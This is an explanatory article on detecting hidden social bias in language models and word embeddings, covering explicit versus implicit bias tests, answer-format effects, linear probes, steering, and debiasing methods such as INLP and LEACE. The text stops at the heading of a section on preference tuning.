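# Testing for hidden bias in language models by reading their activations

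## Stated and unstated attitudes, and how activations are read

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, and the result is called a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, match human preferences or avoid harmful output, and the result is called a tuned model. People's writing contains stereotypes about race, gender, religion and much else, and a base model learns them along with grammar and facts. Researchers don't yet know how far the later training removes these stereotypes and how far it only keeps them out of the model's answers.

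Researchers test language models for bias in two main ways. With an explicit measure, they ask the model whether it accepts a statement about a group. With an implicit measure, they set a task that does not ask for an opinion, such as sorting words or matching people to jobs, and infer an association from the pattern of answers. Tuned models often reject a stereotype on the explicit measure but reproduce it on the implicit one. Tuning may have changed the answers to direct questions without removing the associations. But the gap could also come entirely from differences in the measures' questions, answer options and scoring. One way to avoid this problem is to look for the association in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, instead of in its answers.

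### The gap between direct and indirect tests

The best-known demonstration comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 existing bias tests, and it did very well. It chose "not enough info" 98% of the time on questions without enough information to answer, and it treated social groups almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions about people.

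Their word association task gives the model two names or labels, say Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words. The model has to write one of the two names after each word. Let $X_a$ be the words that the stereotype ties to name $s_a$, let $X_b$ be those that it ties to $s_b$, and let $N(s,X)$ count the words from $X$ that the model paired with $s$. Then

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1.$$

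A score of 1 means the model assigned every word in line with the stereotype, −1 means it assigned every word against it, and 0 means it leaned neither way. In one run on school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them scientific. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In a run with the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", so the score was 1.

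In the second task, the model makes a decision. For instance, GPT-4 writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then recommends which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. A choice that follows the stereotype scores 1 and the reverse scores 0, so an unbiased model averages 0.5.

Bai and colleagues ran both tasks on eight tuned models: two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and four from the Llama family. The prompts, 33,600 of them for word association, covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Average scores were on the stereotyped side of the baseline in both tasks (t = 76.39 for word association, t = 36.25 for decisions), and 19 of the 21 stereotypes showed an effect in each task. With that many prompts, even a small average difference from the baseline can produce a large t. The effects were weaker for decisions than for word association.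 In GPT-4, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-unit increase in the word association score. For that analysis, though, the model did the word association task first in the same prompt, so its word pairings were in its context when it made the decision.

The claim that tuned models carry a "covert" bias goes back to *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study compared the traits that models predicted for writers of African American English and of Standardized American English, without naming race. Its most relevant comparison here is between GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the traits that the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the group was named,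 but stayed at about −1.1 for the dialect.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by applying three methods of preference tuning to a single base model, Llama 3 8B. Preference tuning adjusts a model toward the answers that people chose over others. The pattern of dialect associations persisted under all three methods, while associations with named racial groups changed more. The dialect pattern was unusual even before tuning, with Llama 3 associating African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits. Increasing size seems to have a similar effect to tuning. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that explicit bias falls and implicit bias rises as models and their training data grow.

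Results for newer models are less consistent. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks, ranging from open choices between two groups to filling in a blank. The work comes from Enkrypt AI, a company that sells safety tools. The paper claims that models go against stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones, but the averages for each model only partly support this. The share of stereotyped answers was higher on the implicit tasks for three models and lower for the other four. One of those four, OpenAI's smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 0.848 on the explicit tasks and 0.471 on the implicit ones.

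Scores vary more within each group of tasks than between the groups. Among the tasks that Kumar and colleagues class as explicit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.910 on picking a person for a role and 0.156 on judging which of two sentences was more plausible. Among the implicit tasks, it scored 0.989 on filling in blanks and 0.149 on continuing a story. These numbers support the headline's claim that measured bias depends heavily on the task, but not its claim that the dividing line runs between explicit and implicit tasks.

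### What the answer format contributes

If a model has no view on whether men or women manage better and must choose between Ben and Julia, it picks Ben half the time, so the unbiased value is 50%. If it must agree or disagree with "women are bad at managing people", it disagrees every time, so the unbiased value is 0%. If a model instead gives Ben a 55% probability and the software always takes the more probable answer, it picks Ben every time and scores 100% on the forced choice. Its agreement with the blunt statement can stay at 0%, so a slight lean can produce the largest possible gap between the two scores.

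Refusals make this worse, because the score depends on how they are counted. For example, a model might face 100 forced choices, refuse 20, follow the stereotype in 48 and go against it in 32. Excluding the refusals gives a score of 48/80, or 60%, which looks biased, while counting them as unstereotyped answers gives 48%, which looks fair. The problem hardly comes up on an agreement scale, because a refusal and a "disagree" both count as not agreeing. The models that Bai and colleagues tested refused in 20% of the decision tests and in none of the word association tests.

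Both problems affect published numbers. Kumar and colleagues leave refusals out of the score. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the prompts that asked it to pick a person and chose the stereotyped option in all the others, for a score of 1.00. If refusals counted as unstereotyped, the score would be 0.77 at most. Their story-continuation task offers three options, one of them stereotyped, so random guessing would score 0.33, but they compare its scores with 0.5, as they do for the other tasks.

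The clearest evidence that format matters comes from putting the same content in different formats. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote 360 questions about gender as multiple choice, agreement scales and free text, and gave them to three small tuned models. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three on multiple choice and the least biased in free text. On the agreement scales, strong ratings in both directions cancelled out to averages near zero. In free text, the models more often declined to commit, which also pulls the score toward zero. Format and task are hard to separate even here, since each agreement rating concerns one person at a time. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 a yes-or-no question about one person instead of a choice between two, the bias shrank but did not vanish.

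Format is probably not the full explanation, however. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares question-answering prompts that name a group with ones that only hint at it through a characteristic. On questions without enough information to answer, all eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) showed more bias with hints than with names, with a median difference of 0.25. When the characteristic was neutral or absent, the same models answered 93 to 100% of the questions correctly, so the layout of the prompt alone did not cause the errors. The closed commercial models showed almost no bias with either names or hints.

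The implicit scores also change when the format stays the same. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave newer models the word association task with and without written reasoning before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 with reasoning on. For OpenAI, the score was 0.413 for GPT-4.1 without reasoning and 0.130 for o3 with it, though these are two separate models. Scores for Gemini and Llama hardly changed.

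The word "implicit" is also questionable. In psychology it refers to automatic associations, which researchers usually measure by reaction times. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people a version of the word association task, in which they assigned street-language and standard Dutch words to names. In 100 of 160 runs, participants assigned every word to the stereotyped name, which suggests that they noticed the two categories and sorted by them on purpose. Across the language models, scores on this task had a correlation of 0.58 with direct ratings when the prompt didn't name the groups. For people, the correlation between a reaction-time test and direct ratings was 0.19. The two measures may therefore draw on the same learned associations in a model. *The Four Deadly Sins of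 Implicit Attitude Research* warns psychologists against inferring two kinds of attitude from two kinds of test. It is safer to use "explicit" and "implicit" only to describe the tests.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates the list in turn, using the text that came before. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "bat". Its list may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The list at a given layer is called the activation, or hidden state. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

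The activation $h$ of a piece of text at some layer is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. At the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token $t$, roughly $z_t=u_t\cdot h$, where $u_t$ is a list of learned weights for that token. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Tuning changes the model's weights, so it can change where a text lands in the space, how much a given position affects the output, or both.

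A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They collect texts with a known label, for example sentences about women and sentences about men, record $h$ for each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{label}=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out high for one group and low for the other. They then test the probe on texts that they held back. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, after some preprocessing, from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. The model's own weights stay as they were throughout.

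The weights $w$ point in a direction in the space, along which the label varies. A cruder way to find such a direction needs no classifier. Take the mean activation $\mu_A$ of one group of texts and the mean $\mu_B$ of the other, subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

$$v=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert}.$$

The two methods can give different results. A probe puts weight on whatever helps separate the examples. The difference in means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, including their topic or length unless those are balanced.

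The projection score $s=h\cdot v$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$. If $v$ runs from male to female, a high score for a sentence about a nurse means that the sentence's activation lies toward the female end.

A projection score is a passive measurement, like a thermometer reading. To find out whether the model's output depends on the direction, researchers change the activation while the model runs. Ablation removes the part that lies along the direction:

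$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of it:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

If the answers shift, the direction has some influence on them. If they do not, either the model does not use the direction on that task, or the researchers picked the wrong layer or direction.

### A worked example

In a toy model, each activation has only two numbers. The gender direction is $v=(1,0)$, with positive values meaning female, so the projection score is the first number. The output depends on the gender direction through a single weight.

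| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1.5, 3) | (0.9, 3.4) |
| Electrician | (−1.2, 2.5) | (−0.7, 2.8) |
| Gap along the gender direction | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Weight from this direction to the output | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expressed gap | 2.7 | 0.16 |

Before tuning, the gap between the two occupations is 1.5 − (−1.2) = 2.7, and all of it reaches the output. Tuning shrinks the internal gap to 0.9 − (−0.7) = 1.6 and cuts the weight to 0.1, so the expressed gap is 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16. Tuning therefore removes 94% of the association from the output but only 41% from the activations.

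Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell this case from one in which tuning shrank the internal gap to 0.16 and left the weight at 1. The difference could matter later, because most of the old gap is still there in this case, and further training or an unusual prompt might raise the weight again. This is the main argument for reading activations. But someone who sees only the gap of 1.6 cannot tell whether the weight is 0.1 or 1, and so cannot tell whether the model behaves in a biased way.

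Steering measures the weight. Adding $\alpha=2$ along $v$ to the electrician's activation moves the output by 2 before tuning and by 0.2 after it. Adding $\alpha=20$ after tuning would also move the output by 2. But that is more than twelve times the gap between the occupations and far outside anything ordinary text produces in this toy model, so a dramatic result from very strong steering is weak evidence about ordinary behaviour.

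Ablation sets the first number to zero for both occupations, which closes the gap along $v$. The second numbers still differ, by 0.5 before tuning and by 0.6 after. If the second number tracked something like care work, which much writing associates with women, a new probe could recover part of the gender association from it. Finding no gap along one direction therefore doesn't prove that the association is gone. In a real model, a middle layer affects the output through many further layers rather than a single multiplication, so researchers have to estimate the weight by intervening and observing the effect.

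### Three senses of "format-independent"

People who favour internal measures sometimes call them independent of format. The phrase can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Reading activations can remove the need to parse an answer. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words and used its weights as a direction. They then measured the projection score of the word "person" on that direction after strings of descriptions such as "white" or "black". They got a score whether the model went on to pick an option or to refuse. Like every projection score, theirs needs no 50% or 0% baseline and no rule for counting refusals.

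It can also mean that the reading stays about the same when the sentence is reworded. If "a nurse walked in" and "the person at the door was a nurse" give very different scores, the score depends on the wording as much as on the occupation. This can happen because $h$ in the formula $s=h\cdot v$ depends on the entire text up to that point. Researchers therefore have to check that the gap between groups is large compared with the scatter across phrasings. Context can also change the readings. When Zhang and colleagues added a request to avoid stereotypes, the spread of scores across groups fell by 73 to 88% on average, depending on the model.

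The most demanding meaning is that readings are comparable across models. Two models trained separately have unrelated coordinates, so a direction from one is meaningless in the other. A base model and its tuned version start from the same coordinates, but tuning can stretch or rotate the space. In the toy model, the gap was 2.7 before tuning and 1.6 after. If tuning had also doubled every activation, the gap would be 3.2, larger than the original, even though the occupations would have the same relative positions as with a gap of 1.6. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the scores corrects for stretching but not for rotation. Refitting the direction in the tuned model handles rotation, but the two models are then measured along different directions.

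### Encoded, used, endorsed

An association is encoded if someone can read it from the activations. The evidence is a probe or projection score that works on texts held back from training. In the toy model, the link between nurses and women is encoded before and after tuning.

An association is used if it affects the output. Researchers can test this by ablating the direction or steering along it and checking whether the answers change. A model can use an association strongly or weakly, as with the weights of 1 and 0.1, and its use depends on the task. For example, a model could use an association when assigning people to workshops but not when answering a question about fairness.

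A model endorses an association if it treats it as its own judgement. This is the strongest claim and the hardest to test, because a model can use an association without endorsing it. A model that replies "not enough info" to a loaded question may need the stereotype to recognise that the question is loaded, in which case ablating the association would make the answer worse. Bai and colleagues similarly say that a model with no such associations might be unable to detect stereotypes. A model also has to represent opinions it does not hold in order to report what other people think or write dialogue for a bigot. Evidence of endorsement would have to rule out these other uses, for instance by comparing the activations when a model gives a judgement as its own with those when it attributes the same judgement to someone else. An answer of "I disagree" does not rule out endorsement, since tuning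 can train the model to say that.

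## Debiased word embeddings in which gender can still be recovered

Removing one direction from a vector can leave an association readable from the rest of it. Researchers first studied this problem closely in static word embeddings, which predate large language models. A static embedding is a table with one vector, or list of numbers, for each word. "Bat" has the same vector in a text about caves as in one about baseball, whereas a language model computes a new activation each time the word appears.

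The training program learns the vectors from the company that words keep, so words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Differences between vectors carry meaning too. The step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen", and it is also close to the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

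### The word embedding association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the reaction-time test that psychologists use on people. Their word embedding association test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. For example, $X$ might hold female names such as Amy and Lisa, $Y$ male names such as John and Paul, $A$ family words and $B$ career words. Each name $w$ gets a score for how much closer it is to the family words than to the career words:

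$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two sets of names, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}.$$

If female names average 0.10, male names average −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then $d$ is 1.5. To get a p-value, researchers shuffle the names between $X$ and $Y$ many times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

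Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe, an embedding of text from the web, and reproduced the human preference for flowers over insects along with human biases about race and gender. Some of the associations accurately reflected how many women work in each occupation. However, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

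### Projecting out a gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to remove gender stereotypes from a word embedding. They worked mainly with 300-dimensional word2vec vectors learned from Google News articles, and kept 26,377 common words.

To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs of words, such as she and he, woman and man, and Mary and John, and computed the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. A single direction $g$ explained most of the variation in these differences. When they projected occupations onto the line from "he" to "she", homemaker, nurse and receptionist came out as the most female, and maestro, skipper and protege as the most male. The projections correlated at 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

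They then used dictionary definitions to list 218 words that should keep their gender, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. They neutralised all the other words by ablating the direction $g$ and scaling the result back to length 1. Finally, they adjusted gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally far from both. Before this step, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

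The method did well on Bolukbasi and colleagues' tests. They had the embedding generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he" before and after debiasing, and the share that crowdworkers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also noticed that gender can link two words that are both supposed to be neutral, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. After debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped down the list of occupations nearest to "softball", but the researchers did not measure how much indirect bias remained across the vocabulary.

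### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether gender could still be recovered from two debiased word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the first by editing the finished vectors of a word2vec embedding. Zhao and colleagues (2018) made the second, GN-GloVe, by changing the training so that most of the gender information would collect in the last number of each vector, which a user could then drop. They also pushed the rest of each neutral word's vector to be at right angles to the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg compared the debiased word2vec embedding with the original, and GN-GloVe with an ordinary GloVe embedding of the same text.

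They chose the words by removing the openly gendered ones from each embedding's vocabulary and projecting the rest onto the line between "he" and "she" in the original, biased version. They labelled the words with the largest projections at each end male-biased and female-biased. They kept these labels fixed, so the tests measured whether the old bias could still be read from the debiased vectors.

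The clustering test applied the k-means algorithm to the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words, splitting their vectors into two groups by distance alone. Random groups would match the male and female labels about 50% of the time. The neighbour test measured the correlation between a word's original bias and the number of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours, both for the vocabulary and for a list of professions. The classifier test used the 5,000 most biased words, with 1,000 for training and the other 4,000 for testing. Its classifier was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries.

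| Test | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, before | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours, vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests with names: family against career words, arts against mathematics, and arts against science. All three associations were still statistically significant in both debiased embeddings, although the largest p-value was 0.0467. They concluded that the two methods mostly hide the bias.

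The clustering result is the most striking but probably the least informative. The most female-biased words in the word2vec vocabulary included "bra", "mums" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie", "burly" and "training camp". Even in an embedding with no stereotypes about jobs, words about underwear and motherhood could form one group and words about sport another. The classifier test is more convincing because its 5,000 words make up about a fifth of the word2vec vocabulary. The profession test is closest to the stereotypes that matter in hiring, and it shows the largest fall in correlation for word2vec.

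The result might also depend on the debiasing method. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) trained an embedding against a second model that tried to predict each word's gender projection. Cluster accuracy fell from 99.4% to 66%, compared with 88.9% for the projection method. But Kenna used only one text, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, which gave 1,312 words, and did not test whether the new vectors were still useful.

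### Why words stereotyped alike stay together

A short calculation shows why the projection changes so little. The similarity of two words with vectors of length 1 is a sum of two parts,

$$w\cdot v=(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)+w_\perp\cdot v_\perp,$$

where $w_\perp$ and $v_\perp$ are what remains after removing the gender direction. Only the first part disappears. In the word2vec embedding, the 327 occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied had an average projection of 0.08, ignoring the sign. Vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. For two occupations at 0.08, the first part is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064.

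Strongly gendered words lose more of their similarity to each other, but usually not enough to separate them. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a projection of 0.3 onto the gender direction and a similarity of 0.5. Removing the direction subtracts 0.09, and scaling the vectors back to length 1 brings the similarity to 0.41/0.91, or 0.45, so the words are still close. A small similarity that came mostly from gender, such as the one between "receptionist" and "softball", can disappear. "Nurse" and "caregiver" are also both associated with patients, illness and shifts, and removing the gender direction leaves those associations in place.

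As in the toy model, a classifier can therefore recover gender without the old direction, for instance by labelling "caregiver" female from the care-related part of its vector. Arguably, the classifier is then detecting care rather than gender. The difference may not matter much for a hiring system, since a preference against words about care would still disadvantage more women than men. It matters more for describing what the embedding represents.

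### Removing every direction that a linear classifier can use

If gender is spread over many directions, an obvious next step is to keep removing them. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, then removes the direction of the classifier's weights from every vector, which makes that classifier useless. It then trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the process, removing one dimension each round, until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

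On GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words, 35 rounds of INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two genders apart from 100% to 49.3%. The directions to remove have to be learned from the data. A linear classifier scored 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% when Ravfogel and colleagues instead removed ten directions defined by word pairs such as "she" and "he". This is better evidence that hand-picked directions leave linear information behind than *Lipstick on a Pig* provides, because that paper's classifier could draw curved boundaries.

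INLP also passed most of the earlier tests. The two clusters no longer matched gender, and the three WEAT associations were no longer significant. But the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this measure is flawed because "chemist" may count as male-biased just because it is close to the names of other sciences that were originally male-biased.

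Two nonlinear classifiers gave opposite results on the same INLP vectors. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance. A small neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. One failed probe, even a nonlinear one, is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

### The exact condition for linear erasure

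INLP is a search, and it can take dozens of rounds. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the search with a formula, based on a theorem about when linear prediction is impossible. Let $X$ be the vector and $Z$ the class, such as male or female. A linear predictor computes $b+WX$, and a loss function turns its errors into a number to minimise. The loss is convex if averaging several predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. The losses used to train most probes, including squared error and the log loss of logistic regression, are convex. The theorem says that no linear predictor beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean vector:

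$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every class }i.$$

When this holds, $X$ "linearly guards" $Z$. One half of the proof takes two lines. By convexity, replacing each vector with the mean of its class cannot raise the expected loss, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+WX,\,Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big].$$

If all the class means are equal, the prediction on the right is the same for every example, so the linear predictor on the left does no better than a constant. If the means differ, we can start from the best constant prediction under the log loss and lower the loss by changing the weights slightly along the difference in means, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

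For two classes, erasure therefore only has to remove the difference between the two class means. Projecting out the direction of that difference is enough, which explains why one such projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The projection also disturbed the rest of the embedding less, although INLP gave better WEAT scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same operation, but they took their direction from ten word pairs rather than from the mean difference between the words that a later classifier would have to separate.

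The LEACE formula makes the smallest edit that satisfies the condition, measured by mean squared distance from the original vectors. It first rescales the data with a matrix $W$ so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. (This $W$ is not the predictor's weight matrix.) It then finds the part of each rescaled vector that lies along the directions correlated with the class, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result:

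$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the correlated directions and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. With two classes there is only one such direction.

*LEACE* includes an experiment that erases gender from the vectors BERT, an early language model, produces for short biographies of people whose gender and profession are known. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than guessing. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The researchers also measured the gap between how often it correctly classified men and women in the same profession. Across professions, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

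### Four points with equal means

The condition constrains the class averages but not how the points in each class are arranged around them. For example, class A and class B might each contain two points.

| Point | Class | Sum of coordinates | Product of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | B | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | B | 0 | −1 |

Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so the points linearly guard the class, and LEACE would leave them exactly as they are. To see the theorem at work, code A as 1 and B as −1. A linear predictor $b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ then has a mean squared error of

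$$1+b^2+w_1^2+w_2^2.$$

The best choice is to set all three numbers to zero and predict 0 every time. But the product of the coordinates separates the classes perfectly, and so does the absolute value of their sum, which a neural network can compute with two hidden units. The small network that recovered gender after INLP had a hidden layer of this general kind.

The phrase "under a convex loss" also matters here. The predictor $x_1+x_2-1$ has the right sign for three of the four points, so a straight line classifies them with 75% accuracy. Its mean squared error is 4, much worse than the constant predictor's 1, because it predicts −3 for the point (−1, −1), where the right answer is 1. Ravfogel and colleagues define guarding by accuracy, so by their definition these points are not guarded. In practice the difference is small for ordinary probes, because training on a convex loss leads them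 to the constant.

Another weakness of the example is that anyone who knows the first coordinate is 1 can read the class from the second. Something similar can happen when a person's profession is known. Suppose that 90% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% are surgeons, with the shares reversed for men, and that a linear job score is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. Women then average 0.9 and men 0.1. To equalise these averages while keeping nurses one point above surgeons within each gender, an eraser has to lower women's scores by 0.8 relative to men's in both jobs. The score then no longer predicts gender overall, but it now does among nurses, because female nurses score 0.8 lower than male nurses.

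He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. If a binary attribute correlates with a binary task, any edit that blocks linear prediction of the attribute both overall and within each task group also removes the linear signal for the task. They tested LEACE on face photographs with four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. In all four models, information about the erased attribute remained within the task groups. The theorem may help explain why refitting the profession classifier on BERT brought back so much of the gap, though He and colleagues did not test language models.

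### Erasure against nonlinear probes

Newer methods try to block nonlinear classifiers as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced probes of gender in GloVe to near-random accuracy in some settings. Gender became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, so better protection required discarding more of the vector. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures this trade-off between erasure and usefulness across several language models. It reports a better trade-off in more capable models, whose representations keep different properties more separate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and proves that the method removes all nonlinear information under certain conditions on the data. Its tests include gender and profession in BERT.

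There is probably no general way to remove a concept so that no nonlinear classifier can recover it without damaging other information. In the worst case, a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form, and no practical method would find it. *LEACE* therefore conjectures that such erasure is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

Linear erasure also has a reasonable defence. Interpretability research suggests that neural networks store many features along directions, which makes them easier for a model to use than if they were scattered in a complicated pattern. Since a language model's token scores are roughly linear in its last activation, linearly erasing a concept there makes every token's average score the same for both groups. Erasing it at an earlier layer doesn't guarantee this, because the nonlinear layers that follow might rebuild the concept. *LEACE* addresses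 this with "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept again at the input to every layer.

A small edit also makes the result easier to interpret. The researchers scrubbed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from seven Pythia and LLaMA models with up to 30 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the increase came from removing the concept and not from editing as such. A cruder method of linear erasure raised the error to 3.24, which would have made the model look far more dependent on parts of speech than it is. The researchers call for tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech, and a gender stereotype would be one.

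### Whether "hides" is the right word

Gonen and Goldberg are right that the debiasing methods hid the bias from one measurement. The projection on the gender direction went to zero, but other tests still found most of the old pattern. "Hides" can also suggest that the bias still has its old effects, which their experiments do not test. They describe a résumé classifier that learns to favour men from words with male associations, but they did not build one. Whether an association in word vectors affects a decision depends on the system that uses them. The refitted profession classifier is better evidence that such effects can persist, because it did treat men and women differently after the erasure.

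BERT illustrates the difference between information a model encodes and information it uses. Linear probes read parts of speech best from its earlier layers. But when *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time, BERT's predictions changed only slightly for layers up to 8 and worsened most for layer 11.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show what stronger evidence of hiding could look like. They trained small autoencoders to output 16 features and then to stop outputting one of them, B. Their detection score was the chance that an input with B gets a higher output than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In 100 models where B shared an axis with another feature, the score after training was 0.505. Restoring a single number in the output layer raised it to 0.815, because the signal was still present, just below the threshold at which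 the output responds. This held when the internal representation was frozen. When they let the representation change at the same rate as the output layer, a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511, so the training had weakened the signal itself, although more flexible probes still found traces. The output alone did not show whether the signal had been weakened or only kept below the threshold.

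Recoverable gender information can also be useful. A model needs it to connect "queen" with "she", to link ovarian and prostate cancer to different patients, or to answer a question about how many nurses are women. Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept it for words that are gendered by definition, and they admit the choice is partly subjective. "Nursing" can mean a profession open to anyone or breastfeeding, but a static embedding has only one vector for both meanings.

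Sometimes no linear edit can separate two features. In Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders, A and B pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. LEACE removed B, lowering its detection to 0.502, but roughly doubled the error on A.

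## Toxicity representations after preference tuning

Debiasing methods for word embeddings edit the vectors directly. In preference tuning, developers specify only which answers a model should favour, and training changes whatever weights make those answers more likely. Researchers have studied the effect on underlying associations most closely for toxicity (insults, obscenities and threats), because small open models produce a lot of it and software can score it automatically.

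### The objective of direct preference optimization

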